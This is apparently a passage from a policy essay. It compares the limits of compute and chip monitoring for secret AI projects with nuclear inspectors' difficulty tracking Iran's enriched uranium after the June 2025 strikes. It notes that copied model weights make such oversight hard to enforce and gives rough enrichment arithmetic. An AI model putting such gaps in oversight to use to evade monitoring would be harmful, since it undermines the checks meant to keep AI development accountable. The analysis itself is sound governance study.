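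The limit lasts longer if what matters is how many agents a project runs relative to everyone else. Companies and governments with large datacenters would benefit from the same savings and could run far more agents. Epoch AI estimated in spring 2026 that the world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. A million agents running on 200,000 of them would use about one percent of that total, and a smaller share each year if the total kept growing. So facility and chip monitoring can probably prevent a secret project from running more agents than its opponents for some time, but it can't prevent one from running thousands. The Firefox test suggests that some kinds of harm need far fewer.

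### Iran's enriched uranium

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with material that a plant has already made. Satellite images, human sources and trade records helped governments find Iran's enrichment plants, and the attacks of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the ones at Natanz and Fordow. The uranium those plants had produced probably survived, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* by the Arms Control Association, a Washington nonprofit.

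The IAEA had verified 432.9 of the estimated 440.9 kilograms of Iran's uranium enriched up to 60 percent. As solid uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in enrichment, the whole stock would take up about 130 liters, less than a bathtub holds. Iran has to divide it among many containers to prevent a chain reaction, but trucks can still move all of it in one trip.

A satellite may have photographed one trip by chance. *Satellite Image Shows Mysterious Cargo at Iranian Nuclear Site in 2025* (Balluffier, 2026), a summary of a report in *Le Monde*, describes an image from June 9, 2025, of a flatbed truck with 18 large sealed barrels at a tunnel entrance near Isfahan. Experts said the arrangement was consistent with hazardous cargo, but the barrels' contents weren't visible. Some thought the barrels might hold highly enriched uranium, and others thought Iran might have staged the scene. François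 Diaz-Maurin's *Iran likely transferred highly enriched uranium to Isfahan before the June strikes*, an analysis in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues for the claim in its title.

Satellite images were more useful while the tunnels were blocked. Iran International, a news outlet, quoted researchers who had studied an image from July 9, 2025. They saw no earth-moving equipment at any entrance and estimated that Iran would have to clear about 20 meters of rubble or backfill to reach the uranium. Analysts said satellites would easily detect an attempt to dig it out. This was fairly good evidence that the uranium in those tunnels hadn't moved since the strikes, but it couldn't show how much was inside.

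After the IAEA reported vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance in February 2026, outsiders were less sure where the uranium was. In March the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said it believed that a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the tunnels, according to Reuters, so it was possible that some was elsewhere. In June the IAEA wrote that it could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile.

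Inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant in early June 2026, but they have not been to any of the bombed sites since the June 2025 attacks. On November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

The uranium is also harder to monitor because enriching it from 60 percent to weapons grade takes so little work, about 60 SWU for one bomb. About 150 P-2 centrifuges, at 5 SWU a year each, could do that in a little under a month. At the spacing of the small plant described at the start, they would need about 75 square meters, the size of an apartment. The IAEA hasn't had access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021 and can't say how many centrifuges the country has. Like a finished AI model, a stock of 60 percent uranium can be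 used in a much smaller building than the one that produced it.

But uranium can't be copied, so if Iran moved 100 kilograms out of the tunnels, the tunnels would hold 100 kilograms less. To make more, Iran would need a working enrichment plant, which others could look for. If inspectors found 432.9 kilograms, the search would be nearly over, because the missing 8 kilograms would contain less than a fifth of the uranium-235 that the IAEA assumes is needed for a bomb.

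Investigators who found a copy of a model's weights would not learn how many others exist, and deleting it would not reduce the number of agents that the other copies could run. Chips are more like uranium, because inspectors can count them and nobody can copy them like files. But a chip is not used up like the uranium in a bomb, and can later run a different model.
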